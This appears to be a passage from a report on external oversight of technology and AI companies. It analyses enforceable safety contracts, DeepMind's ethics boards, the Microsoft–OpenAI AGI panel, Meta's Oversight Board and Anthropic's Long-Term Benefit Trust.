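The duty to answer is the easiest to enforce, because a judge can check whether a reply exists without deciding whether the product is safe. A duty to consult is harder to enforce, because executives can decide in private before the meeting, and the panel would struggle to prove that they had.

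The usual remedy for a broken contract is money, which a court awards to try to put the injured side where it would have been if the company had kept its promise. A hospital that had to shut down its systems for a week because of a premature release can add up its losses. But an unpaid adviser whose objection the company ignored has lost no income or property, and harm to other people doesn't count as her loss, so she might win her case and receive a token sum such as one dollar.

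A court can also order the company to keep its promise, but normally only where money would be an inadequate remedy, and the judge has some discretion. Such an order is a panel's best remedy against a release, but the panel has to learn of the release in time to seek one. Once a developer has published a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and no order will bring them back.

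Generally, only the parties to a contract can sue over it. Suppose a developer promises a university panel that it will hold back a model that is good at writing malware. It releases the model anyway, and a shop loses its customer records to an attack. The shop would have been better off if the developer had kept its promise, but the shop has no claim under the contract because the developer made the promise to the panel.

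Promises to the whole public are even harder to enforce, because a company that announces a safety policy on its website has usually received nothing in exchange. American courts sometimes enforce a promise made without consideration if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. A security firm that turned down other work to prepare for a promised six-month delay might meet that test, but a user who only felt reassured almost certainly would not.

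### Giving the promise more force

The company can make its promise to someone who would lose money if the company broke it, such as an investor, a large customer or a supplier. That counterparty can show a court its loss and can afford lawyers.

The contract can also name the panel as a *third-party beneficiary*, an outsider whom the parties intend to benefit and who can therefore sue. But a panel that has suffered no loss will still get very little money if it wins.

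Drafters can deal with the panel's lack of a loss by fixing the payment for a breach in advance. American courts generally enforce a fixed sum if it was a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to measure, and refuse to enforce one meant to punish. A payment large enough to deter a profitable release may look like a punishment when the panel itself loses nothing. English courts have been more flexible since 2015, asking whether the sum is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in having the promise kept.

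To avoid the rule against penalties, a contract can let the developer go ahead with a release over the panel's objection if it pays a set fee. A developer that pays does not breach the contract. A court may still treat the fee as a disguised penalty. Even if it doesn't, the panel can no longer block a release when the developer is willing to pay.

A company can put money in *escrow*, which means a neutral agent holds it and pays it out when a stated event occurs. The agent pays on the panel's notice, so the company has to sue if it thinks the notice was wrong, whereas without escrow the panel would have to sue to get the payment. A trust can also make money hard for a company to take back, and Meta uses one to fund its Oversight Board.

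In the earlier example, the release is worth $50 million. If the contract sets a payment of $80 million, but the panel has only a 40% chance of noticing the breach, affording a lawsuit and winning it, the company's expected loss is $32 million, so it releases the product. If escrow raises the chance of payment to 90%, the expected loss is $72 million, so the company waits. If the company could have earned five percentage points more a year by investing the $80 million elsewhere, the escrow costs it $4 million a year even if it never breaks the promise.

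### A sample clause and three ways around it

A simple promise to delay a release might read:

> The Developer shall notify the Panel at least 30 days before it releases Model X. If a majority of the Panel objects in writing within those 30 days, the Developer shall not release Model X until 180 days after the objection.

The developer could avoid a clause that names a single model by releasing the same system under another name, releasing a slightly smaller version and arguing that it is a different product, or transferring the model to a sister company that never signed the contract. The clause should therefore define the models it covers by what they can do, and extend to affiliates and to anyone who takes over the business. If coverage depends on a capability threshold, the developer has an interest in a low score and may run the tests itself, so someone else should be able to repeat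 them.

A developer could also give the panel thirty days but withhold the worrying test results. The panel would then have no reason to object, and the developer would have complied with the contract's wording. A better clause starts the thirty days only when a senior executive certifies that the panel has every relevant result. The developer could still hide results, but a named person would have to sign a false statement, which some executives will refuse to do. The contract also has to list the tests that the developer must run. Otherwise the developer could skip a test that might reveal a problem and still truthfully certify that the panel has every result.

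The easiest way for a developer to escape such a contract is to amend it. If the contract is between the developer and an investor, and the panel is only a beneficiary, the two parties could change it the night before a release. Under the usual American rule, they can alter a beneficiary's rights until the beneficiary has relied on the promise, sued to enforce it or accepted it at a party's request, unless the contract protects those rights. The contract should therefore require the panel's consent to any change, and it is safer still for the panel to sign as a party.

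A revised version could read:

> 1. A "Covered Model" is any model, under any name, that meets the threshold in Schedule A, and any model that the Developer derives from one.
> 2. Neither the Developer nor any affiliate or successor shall release a Covered Model until 30 days after the Developer's chief executive certifies that the Panel has the full results of every test in Schedule B and of any other safety test on the model.
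> 3. If a majority of the Panel objects in writing within those 30 days, the model shall not be released until 180 days after the objection.
> 4. The Panel may enforce this clause in court. No amendment, waiver or termination of this clause has effect without the Panel's written consent.

A fixed payment and an escrow account would strengthen the clause further. The clause only delays a release, and after 180 days the developer may go ahead without fixing anything. This limit should make the clause easier for a company to accept, and perhaps easier to defend under Delaware's rule that directors manage the company. Since Delaware's section 122(18) covers agreements with shareholders, an investor should probably sign alongside the panel.

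The developer can still break the contract and pay damages, or persuade the panel to consent. It can also let the agreement expire, so a two-year clause won't help much with a model that arrives in the third year.

### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014. Two people familiar with the deal told The Information that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology (*Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, 2014). Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, later told The Guardian on the record that DeepMind had accepted Google's offer partly because of this promise, even though the offer wasn't the best one financially. He added that he had not been privy to the details of the negotiations.

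DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, publicly confirmed in January 2016 that the company had convened its ethics board. He described the board as internal and said its main purpose so far was to educate its members. A year later, DeepMind was still refusing to tell The Guardian who the members were or what they discussed.

According to 9to5Google's summary of a 2019 profile in *1843*, The Economist's magazine, DeepMind and Google signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before Google bought DeepMind. The contract reportedly prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally and gave an ethics board sole control of any *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) that DeepMind created, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a broad range of tasks. The claim that the contract was signed comes from one unnamed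 person, and the contract is not public.

If the report is accurate, the contract transferred a remarkable amount of power on paper, but it's hard to see who would have enforced it. If Google and DeepMind were the only parties, Google controlled the only party that could have sued it, because it owned DeepMind after the purchase. The two companies could also have agreed to change the contract. The founders could have avoided this by giving DeepMind's former shareholders or the board itself a right to sue, but the public record doesn't show whether they did.

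DeepMind's managers then spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Slashdot excerpted in *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. Parmy Olson, who wrote the report, told Hendrix (2024), in *The Race for AI Supremacy*, that DeepMind wanted to become a "global interest corporation", an organisation somewhat like a charity or a United Nations body, under an ethics board of prominent outsiders. She said it approached people such as Barack Obama and Al Gore, and that some of those approached agreed to serve.

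In April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that Google had ended the talks. Google reportedly thought a nonprofit-like structure made no sense after it had put so much money into DeepMind, which lost £477 million in 2019. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021) added that a review council of mostly senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's future work. DeepMind confirmed only that it had "discussed and explored different structures" within Alphabet, Google's parent company.

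The failed bid is a reason to doubt that the earlier agreement gave DeepMind much protection. Its leaders would have had less need for a new structure if they already had a contract they trusted. Another possible explanation is that the agreement dealt mainly with AGI and they also wanted independence in their ordinary research.

### The DeepMind Health reviewers

The oversight of DeepMind Health, a unit that worked with British hospitals, is much better documented. When DeepMind launched the unit in February 2016, it announced a panel of independent reviewers. King (2018) called the panel "an unusual and additional mechanism" in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman was proud that the reviewers would have no contracts or pay, because this left them free to criticise the company.

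The reviewers did have a lot of freedom. The panel's chair, Huppert, wrote in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* that they could see anything except confidential patient data and could publish what they found. They also had a budget for their own investigations. They hired a security firm to examine the code and data centre behind Streams, an app that alerted clinicians to possible kidney injuries, and published the firm's full report, which listed a handful of minor failings.

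DeepMind acted on some of the panel's advice. The annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) found that the company's work with patients and the public had changed radically in a year. But the reviewers had complained in 2017 that DeepMind wasn't explaining its relationship with Google, and in 2018 they found the lack of explanation just as conspicuous. They could repeat the criticism in public, but they couldn't make DeepMind respond.

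By 2018 the workload had grown, and the reviewers thought unpaid membership was unsustainable. Under the new terms, each would receive £6,157 a year, sign a pledge and attend at least three of the year's four meetings. They also agreed to give DeepMind five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual review. The terms set out in the report didn't oblige DeepMind to follow a recommendation or to keep the panel.

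The panel ended after about two and a half years, when DeepMind Health did. DeepMind Health's research went back to the main company and its applied work moved to Google Health, and according to Huppert neither adopted an equivalent panel. BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data* quoted an explanation that the panel had been a governance structure for DeepMind Health "as a UK entity". This is the renaming problem on the scale of a whole business, because the work continued under another owner without the oversight. A contract that bound successors would have given the reviewers grounds to object.

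The reorganisation may not have been the only cause. Techzine relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the reviewers and DeepMind had disagreed about access to information, the binding force of recommendations and DeepMind's independence from Google. Huppert's account doesn't mention such a dispute.

Huppert found a drawback in having no confidentiality agreement. DeepMind Health could share its own secrets with the reviewers, but they couldn't learn about Alphabet-level matters that required one. A panel that reviews unreleased AI models would face the same difficulty. Its contract could require members to protect technical secrets but let them announce that they had objected and on what general grounds.

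### The Microsoft–OpenAI expert panel

Microsoft and OpenAI wrote an outside panel into a contract in which both had a lot of money at stake. For years, their agreement had included an unusual term under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Willison (2026) traced how the term changed.

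OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is open to dispute. A 2023 agreement between the companies instead used a financial test, according to a report by The Information that Willison cites. OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

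In October 2025, OpenAI announced a new agreement with Microsoft under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). TechRadar wrote that OpenAI could no longer declare AGI unilaterally. Microsoft had reason to want this check, since a declaration would relieve OpenAI of some of its obligations.

Businesses often use outsiders in this way. For example, a contract for the sale of a company may require the buyer and seller to take disagreements about the final price to an independent accountant, whose answer binds both. If OpenAI had stopped sharing revenue before the panel verified AGI, Microsoft could presumably have sued for the unpaid money, so the panel itself wouldn't have needed a right to sue.

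But the panel would act only after OpenAI had declared AGI, and only to check that declaration. The announcement gave it no authority over whether a model was safe to release, and left out who would choose the experts and what test they would apply.

In February 2026, the two companies jointly stated that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. The table compares the terms the companies made public.

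| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, regardless of technical progress, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | No longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |

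Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead. This seems right for the payments and the exclusive rights, which no longer depend on AGI. But the announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, so the panel might still have a role in ending Microsoft's access to research methods before 2030. Even if it does, it lost most of its role less than six months after the companies announced it.

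The two companies had created the panel by agreement, so they could also take away its work by agreement, without either one breaking a promise. This is a real example of the third evasion of the sample clause, although the companies may have just wanted more predictable terms.

### Whom these contracts protect

The history of the AGI clause supports a general objection to relying on contracts between companies. Each company bargains for its own interests, and the public takes no part in the negotiations. Microsoft's interest in the panel was commercial, because it stood to lose money if the experts verified AGI, whether or not the technology was safe. When both companies preferred a fixed schedule of payments, nobody else had a right to insist on keeping the panel. The public may not even know what such a contract contains, as with the agreement that DeepMind and Google reportedly signed.

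The main reply is that a party with money at stake has a reason to enforce its rights. It will read the reports, notice a missed deadline and pay for a lawsuit, while volunteer advisers may do none of these things. The public can benefit even if the party acts selfishly. For example, a hospital that insists on a safety review because it fears lawsuits also protects its patients.

This reply works only to the extent that the party's losses match the public's. Suppose a hospital group has a contractual right to delay a model that an outside panel opposes. An early release would earn the developer $50 million but cause $30 million of expected harm to the hospitals and $200 million to everyone else. The hospitals would sue if the developer ignored them. But the developer could offer them $40 million to waive the delay. Both would come out $10 million ahead, and the rest of the public would bear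 the $200 million of expected harm.

The hospitals in this example are good at enforcing the contract but should not be able to waive it alone. If the panel must also consent to a waiver, the developer can't get out of the contract just by paying the hospitals, at least as long as the panel's members can't take the developer's money. The hospitals would still supply the lawyers and the proof of loss.

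A developer could also choose a counterparty whose losses are closer to the public's. An insurer that covers harm to third parties pays when other people get hurt, so it could make the panel's approval a condition of the policy. If the developer ignored the panel, the insurer could refuse to pay claims arising from the release, without having to sue. That would hurt the developer, but it could also leave victims uncompensated if the developer ran out of money. The insurer would also have a financial reason to prevent harm only up to the policy's limit, which might be far below the cost of a disaster. A public authority has a broader duty, and OpenAI has made agreements with state attorneys general, but an official who can enforce such an agreement can usually also agree to relax it.

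## Meta's Oversight Board: binding rulings under a charter

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Facebook, as Meta was then called, announced the idea in 2018 while it faced public anger over privacy and hate speech. The Board selected its first cases in October 2020. Its members are experts on free speech and human rights from around the world. They can order Meta to remove a post or put one back. They can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, but Meta may refuse them.

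In 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, promised that a Board decision would bind the company "even if I or anyone at Facebook disagrees with it", as The Verge reported in *Facebook's 'Supreme Court' can overrule Zuckerberg, per new charter*. Axon, by contrast, had promised only to consult its ethics board.

Facebook wrote its promise into a *charter*, the document that sets out an advisory body's powers. A charter isn't automatically enforceable. Its legal force depends on the legal arrangements that support it, which here are a trust, a company the trust owns, and several contracts.

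### The documents behind the Board

In October 2019 Facebook created the Oversight Board Trust under Delaware's law on trusts that have a purpose but no beneficiary. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take back the money it has paid in. Under the current trust agreement (Oversight Board, 2026), the trust owns a limited liability company (LLC). The LLC employs the Board's staff and pays Board members under individual contracts, so none of them works for Meta. The charter (Oversight Board, 2023) also mentions a contract under which the LLC provides services to Meta.

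Three to six individual trustees make most of the trust's decisions and manage the LLC. A corporate trustee, a bank or trust company, holds the money. In the table, "trustees" means the individuals. The table draws on the trust agreement, the charter and the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), which contain the detailed procedures.

| Document | What it governs | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
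| Trust agreement | The money and the trustees | The trustees, with Meta's consent |
| LLC agreement | The company that employs the staff | The trustees |
| Charter | The Board's powers | A majority of the trustees, a majority of the Board, and Meta, all together |
| Bylaws, article 1 | The Board's own procedures | Two-thirds of the Board, plus Meta for changes to how the Board reviews cases |
| Bylaws, article 2 | Meta's duties to the Board | Meta, but two-thirds of the Board must agree before it can take away any of the Board's authority |
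| Bylaws, article 3 | How users appeal | Meta, after consulting the Board |
| Bylaws, article 4 | The trust and the LLC | The trustees, with the consent of Meta and the corporate trustee |

The trustees must also consent to any change that Meta or the Board makes to the bylaws. Meta alone therefore can't pass an amendment that removes the Board's power over posts. But the same rules let Meta block any amendment that would give the Board more power.

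### Who chooses the members and the trustees

Meta picked the first co-chairs, then chose the other original members with them. Now a committee of members screens candidates, the whole Board votes on them, and the trustees formally appoint them. Members serve three-year terms, up to a maximum of three. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but never for a decision about content, which is the protection that Schuett and colleagues recommend for ethics boards. Under the bylaws, the LLC's managers need the trustees' consent to remove anyone, but this adds no separate check because the managers and trustees are the same people.

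Meta has more influence over the trustees. It appoints them for a first term of two years and later terms of three. It can tell a trustee to resign, without giving a reason, in the last six months of a term or the early months of a renewed one. At other times it can remove a trustee only after a formal accusation of serious misconduct or crime. The job pays at least $200,000 a year, which gives trustees a financial reason to avoid displeasing Meta.

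But the trustees have no role in deciding cases. To change the Board's rulings through them, Meta would have to replace them as their terms ended, then wait for the new trustees to reject the Board's candidates or cut its budget, which would be much more complicated than ending its own funding.

### Could anyone make Meta obey?

Under the charter, Meta must carry out each ruling promptly "unless implementation of a resolution could violate the law". The charter sets no penalty if Meta fails to do so and gives no one an express right to sue, so enforcement depends on ordinary contract and trust law.

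A user who wins a case would probably struggle to enforce the trust agreement or the service contract, having signed neither. The Board's members have contracts with the LLC but not with Meta. The trustees have a better argument, because everyone who funds the trust commits in the trust agreement that their platforms "intend to follow" the Board's decisions on content. Meta could reply that it did intend to follow them and later changed its mind. The agreement also treats the charter as a guideline for the trustees, which makes it harder to argue that the charter is an enforceable contract.

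The LLC may have the best claim. If its service contract obliges Meta to carry out rulings, the LLC could sue for breach and ask a court to order compliance. But the Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* doesn't list that contract among the published documents, so outsiders can't check. The trust may also have someone appointed to enforce it, but that person could probably do little about Meta, which isn't a trustee.

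The rulings may be legally binding, but the public documents don't establish it. No regulator backs them either, unlike the privacy committee that a 2019 US order required Facebook to create. Meta probably complies mainly because breaking such a public promise would look bad and because complying requires little of the company.

### One case from appeal to enforcement

In 2026 someone used AI to make a fake video, or *deepfake*, of a local politician in Scotland talking about immigration. Meta left it on Facebook. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Board overruled the company and found that the video contained hate speech against refugees. On 17 September it ordered Meta to remove this video and a deepfake of a Muslim campaigner, and made nine recommendations (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*).

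Under the bylaws, a case of this kind goes through the following steps:

1. A user reports a post, Meta leaves it up, and the user loses an appeal inside Meta. The user then has 15 days to apply to the Board. Meta can also refer cases that it considers significant and difficult.
2. A committee of the Board decides by majority vote whether to take the case, normally within 90 days. The Board may turn down any case, including one from Meta.
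3. Five members form a panel, with at least one from the region that the post mainly affects. Meta supplies the post, its history and the company's reasons. The panel can ask for more, but Meta can refuse if it decides that the panel doesn't reasonably need the information, or on grounds such as privacy and legal privilege.
4. Every panel member has to vote. The full Board then sees the draft, and a majority can send the case to a new panel. The Board aims to publish its decision within 90 days of announcing the case. Meta may check the text for personal data but can't change its substance.
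5. Meta has seven days to carry out the ruling. It must also look for identical posts in a similar context and deal with them if it has the technical capacity.
6. Meta has 60 days to reply in public to any recommendations.

For the two deepfakes, these limits gave Meta until 24 September to remove the videos and until 16 November to answer the nine recommendations.

If every stage takes the maximum time ordinarily allowed, about 200 days pass between Meta's final decision and enforcement of the Board's ruling. By then most people who were going to see the post will have seen it. In urgent cases the Board can use an expedited procedure that takes at most 30 days, but Meta decides what happens to the post in the meantime.

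The Board also issues *policy advisory opinions*, which give Meta general guidance on a rule at the company's request. Like recommendations, they are only procedurally binding. The answers to the five questions differ considerably between the two kinds of power.

| Question | Rulings on posts | Recommendations and advisory opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions does the power cover? | Whether eligible content stays up, comes down or carries a warning | Meta's content rules and how it enforces them |
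| What sets it off? | An appeal or a referral that the Board accepts | A case, or a request from Meta |
| What follows if the company disregards the body? | A public breach of the charter, and perhaps of the service contract | Meta must publish a reply, but can refuse |
| Who can enforce that consequence? | Possibly the LLC or the trustees | Mostly the press, users and campaigners |
| Who can repeal it? | Meta, the trustees and the Board together, though Meta can let the money run out | The same |

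### Donald Trump's suspension

The Board's most famous case shows how much discretion a binding ruling can leave to the company. On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol. Facebook removed two of his posts that day and suspended his accounts indefinitely the next. Two weeks later it referred the suspension to the Board, which had ruled on only nine cases by the time it decided this one, according to Fortune (2021).

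On 5 May the Board upheld Facebook's decision to suspend Trump, because his posts had praised people engaged in violence. But it objected to making the suspension indefinite, a penalty that Facebook's rules did not contain. It gave the company six months to review the matter and choose a penalty its rules allowed. The Board declined to choose one itself because it thought Facebook was trying to avoid responsibility for the decision.

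In June Facebook set Trump's suspension at two years and published new penalties for public figures who encourage unrest. Meta restored his accounts in February 2023.

The ruling upheld Facebook's decision to suspend Trump in January but barred it from leaving the suspension open-ended. Facebook could have complied by restoring his accounts within weeks or by banning him for life, so the company still decided whether he would return, which was the question most people cared about.

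The case also tested the Board's access to information. Facebook declined to answer seven of the Board's 46 questions, including some about whether the platform's design had helped Trump's posts spread, which may have mattered more than the posts themselves.

The Board added 19 recommendations, and Facebook said in June 2021 that it had committed to 15 of them in full. One recommendation called for a policy on how to respond to crises, which Meta didn't create until August 2022. For more than a year, a count of commitments would have included a change that Meta had not yet made.

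### Decisions made and recommendations adopted

Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reports that by April 2026 the Board had published more than 200 decisions on particular moderation disputes, out of millions of requests. Even if "millions" means only two million, that is about one decision per 10,000 requests.

Meta has obeyed the rulings, according to the Oversight Board's report on its first five years, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*. This is limited evidence of the Board's leverage, because Meta gains almost nothing by keeping one disputed post up or down, so even a small risk of embarrassment is enough to make it comply. Its compliance in 200 such cases doesn't show whether it would obey a ruling that cost it a billion dollars.

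Recommendations can affect far more people, but it's harder to count how many Meta has followed. In its five-year report, the Board wrote that Meta had "implemented" 75% of more than 300 recommendations. Engadget described the same figure as the share for which Meta had agreed to at least some changes. In September 2026, the home page of the Oversight Board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024) listed more than 250 recommendations, with 60% implemented or in progress. The page may have been out of date, but its figure also includes recommendations still in progress, which is a much looser standard than "implemented".

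A few examples from the five-year report show how much the definition matters.

| What the Board recommended | What Meta did | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users which specific rule their post broke | Has done this since 2024 | Implemented |
| Create a framework for judging its work during elections | Reported in June 2025 that it had one | Reported, but the Board had not yet seen it in use |
| Publish its full definition of hate groups' symbols | Committed to a public update | Promised |
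| List the exceptions to its rules in one place | Was still studying this in the first half of 2025 | Under assessment |
| Publish data on how accurately it enforces its rule on violent speech | Has not provided the data | Not done |

Meta has adopted 20% of these five if only the first counts, 60% if the report and the promise also count, and 80% if the one Meta was still assessing is included too. The five aren't a representative sample, but any headline percentage also depends on what counts as adoption.

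The 75% and 60% figures come from the Board, which has an interest in showing that it matters. Its staff ask Meta for proof of each change and publish their own assessment, which is a better test than accepting Meta's claims but isn't an outside audit. Independent researchers can check recommendations that changed a published rule, but they would need Meta's internal data to check many of the other recommendations.

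### Changes that the Board could not stop

In January 2025 Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. Meta had sometimes asked the Board for advice before major policy changes, but it didn't consult the Board on these. In April the Board criticised Meta for acting "hastily" (Rooprai, 2026, *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028*).

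Meta had broken no rule, because under the charter it sets its own content policy and chooses when to request an advisory opinion. Its control over policy also affects binding rulings, since the Board judges posts under Meta's own policies and values. Suppose the Board orders Meta to remove an insult that breaks its rules on hate speech, and Meta then deletes that part of the rules. The ruling on the first post stands, but the next person to post the same insult may be within the rules. The Board can cite human rights standards against this result, and it gives them a lot of weight, but it can't rewrite the policy.

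Many other decisions are outside the Board's remit. Under its bylaws, users can't appeal decisions about private messages, WhatsApp, Facebook's marketplace or spam, or about posts that Meta removed because of copyright or a legal obligation. The Board also can't order Meta to change the algorithms that decide which posts people see.

Meta can widen the Board's remit. The 2025 bylaws list appeals about whole profiles as something for the future, and the Board has since begun to examine disabled accounts. In June 2026 it found that one ban raised "serious questions" (MediaPost, *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, 2026). In December it took up another ban, of an Instagram account with Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture (Oversight Board, *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*, 2026).

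The Board can also make public statements when it has no case to decide, but these have the same force as any other public criticism. In October 2026, its co-chairs issued a statement about elections and Meta's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account (Oversight Board, 2026).

### Funding through 2028

Because the trust is irrevocable, Meta can't retaliate against a ruling by demanding its money back. But the trust agreement doesn't oblige Meta to pay for the Board's work once that money runs out. The trustees may recommend more funding, and Meta can accept or reject the recommendation "in its sole and absolute discretion".

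In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year to the Oversight Board for the next three years. On 2 April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told members it might stop funding the Board after 2028. Unnamed sources said that Meta had cut the budget significantly, had signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and was referring fewer cases. Meta was trying to save money for its AI infrastructure.

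Later that month, Meta told Engadget that "nothing has changed" and that it had committed to funding the Board through 2028. However, a source told Engadget that Meta had so far paid only half of the 2028 funding, and that the full amount was already smaller than in earlier years.

On 28 May the Board announced that Meta had promised more money to secure the Board's operations through 2028. *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, the announcement by co-chair Carozza, gives no figure, and an early Reuters story said the Board had not disclosed one. A fuller Reuters story from the same day, by Rooprai and Singh, reported that the Board had secured $13 million, so the Board seems to have supplied the number after its first announcement.

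Meta's $13 million is less than half of one year's funding for the Board at the 2024 rate. The money covers a funding gap, but *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026) noted that Meta may still plan to end its support after 2028.

In the cost model, this makes repeal easy for a patient company. Meta would need the agreement of the trustees and the Board to abolish the Board's powers by amending the charter, but it can stop paying without anyone's agreement and face only bad publicity. The powers would then remain on paper, with nobody left to use them. The Board's members know this and might hesitate to anger Meta in the years when it is deciding whether to renew its funding, though their criticism of Meta in 2025 and 2026 suggests that they haven't been very timid so far.

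### Does the Board change Meta or protect it?

Critics often say that the Board lends Meta legitimacy but affects very little of what the company does. When accused of having too much power over speech, Meta can point to an independent body of distinguished experts. In return, it has given up control of a few hundred posts and paid the Board more than $280 million. That is about $1.4 million per decision, though the money also pays for other work and the Board may not have spent all of it. Meta could consider this worthwhile if the Board makes governments less likely to regulate it.

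The Board's defenders say that the number of posts is the wrong measure. Each case makes Meta explain a decision that it would otherwise have made in private, and the recommendations can then change the rule for everyone. The five-year report gives several examples:

- Meta stopped treating a slogan against Iran's supreme leader, which can mean either "death to" or "down with", as a threat during protests. Instagram posts containing it rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts.
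- Meta relaxed its rule on the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", which had led to more removals than any other single word. The Board's data team found a 19.5% rise in daily posts containing the word that had more than 50,000 views.
- The Board made 32 recommendations about *cross-check*, a programme that gave posts by prominent users extra review before Meta removed them. Harmful posts could stay up for weeks in the meantime. Meta later reported that it had cut the time taken by 96% for 90% of the reviews in the queues.

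These changes are much larger than any single ruling could produce. But the figures only compare two periods, so we can't tell from them what would have happened without the Board. People may have used the Iranian slogan more because the protests grew. Cross-check was already a scandal before the Board examined it, because a whistleblower had revealed the programme to the press, so Meta would probably have made some reforms to it anyway. The Board did get Meta to admit to "a lack of governance", which might not have come out otherwise.

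The duty to reply seems to work best when Meta has no strong view. Executives may not know that one word causes so many mistaken removals, and when the Board asks about it publicly, somebody has to look into it. The Board also criticized the January 2025 changes, which Zuckerberg himself reportedly led, but Meta didn't restore the old policy. The Board argues that even a rejected recommendation can give campaigners and journalists the information they need to press Meta later. This is plausible, but it makes the Board's influence very hard to disprove, since almost any later change could count as a delayed success.

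The criticism is strongest if people believe the Board controls more than it does. A regulator who knows that the Board has no authority over Meta's algorithms or business model has little reason to go easier on the company because of it. Whether the Board has led regulators to go easier on Meta is an open question.

### The Board and AI developers

The Board already has some experience with AI. After it criticised Meta's rules on manipulated media, Meta began to label AI-generated images, audio and video. Over 29 days in October 2024, users saw more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram. They clicked on the labels of only 6 million items on Facebook and 13 million on Instagram. The Board has since urged Meta to invest in better tools for detecting AI content. It has also published a report, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, on how well large language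 models, the systems behind chatbots, protect free expression.

Some members want the Board to oversee AI companies too. Suzanne Nossel, for example, responded to Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models by arguing that Claude also needed outside oversight. Engadget reported that the Board began talks with Meta in autumn 2025 about working with other companies, and that some AI companies had privately said they were open to it. Meta had not agreed by April 2026. In May, Carozza wrote that the Board would share its lessons with AI developers, which is a more modest plan than overseeing them.

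The stated purpose of the Oversight Board's trust covers "one or more online platforms", so the wording doesn't limit the Board to Meta. But the trustees need Meta's consent to amend the trust agreement, set up a new company or move money to another trust. Meta has a reason to refuse, since the Board's members have spent years learning confidential details of its systems and would be advising its competitors. A company that creates an outside body this way can keep it from serving other companies.

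Even if an AI developer agreed to be bound, as Meta did, only part of the model would carry over. Some decisions at AI companies resemble those the Board already reviews. For example, if a developer banned a mining engineer for asking about explosives, an outside panel could order it to restore the account. The developer would comply by changing one entry in a database.

A chatbot's answers are harder to review. Meta can remove a disputed Facebook post without affecting anything else. But if a panel rules that a chatbot should have answered a question about an election, the developer usually can't fix that one answer alone. It has to change the model's instructions or training, which will affect millions of other conversations. Under Meta's arrangement, the board can only recommend changes that broad, and the company can refuse them. A developer that copied the charter word for word might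 therefore be bound by almost no rulings except those about accounts.

Releases of new models are even harder to govern this way, because the Board corrects decisions after the company has made them. Meta can restore a wrongly removed post six months later, even if most of its audience has gone. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but this won't undo any harm the model has already done, and it can't recall published weights at all. A binding ruling would have to come before the release, and the developer would have to wait for it. Under the Board's expedited procedure, by contrast, Meta can act as it likes until the ruling arrives.

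The duty to reply would be easier for a developer to copy, since it leaves the final decision with the company. But the timing would have to change here too. Meta can answer the Board up to 60 days after a ruling, whereas a developer would need to publish its panel's objections and its own reply before releasing the model, while employees, customers and regulators still had time to react.

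## Anthropic's trust: the power to appoint directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) gives outsiders a role in choosing the directors who oversee the company. This role comes at an earlier stage than that of Meta's Oversight Board, which corrects decisions after Meta has made them. The trust has up to five trustees, none of whom owns a stake in Anthropic, and it elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The OpenAI Foundation has a comparable right to appoint directors at OpenAI's for-profit arm.

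### Choosing the people who decide

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Friday, and on Monday its outside trustees conclude that the model could help someone build a biological weapon. Trustees with a veto could use it that afternoon. Trustees with only an appointment right have to work through other people:

1. They try to persuade the directors they elected to oppose the release.
2. If those directors disagree, the trustees remove them and elect replacements.
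3. The new directors win a board vote and order the executives to stop.

Finding several qualified people willing to join a large company's board can take months, so the model would probably be released before the new directors had met.

The right to appoint directors reaches much further than a veto, which covers only decisions listed in advance. Directors can demand documents, change budgets, start an investigation and dismiss the chief executive. If a chief executive were hiding bad test results, trustees with only a veto wouldn't know which releases to stop, but a suspicious board could investigate and hire a replacement.

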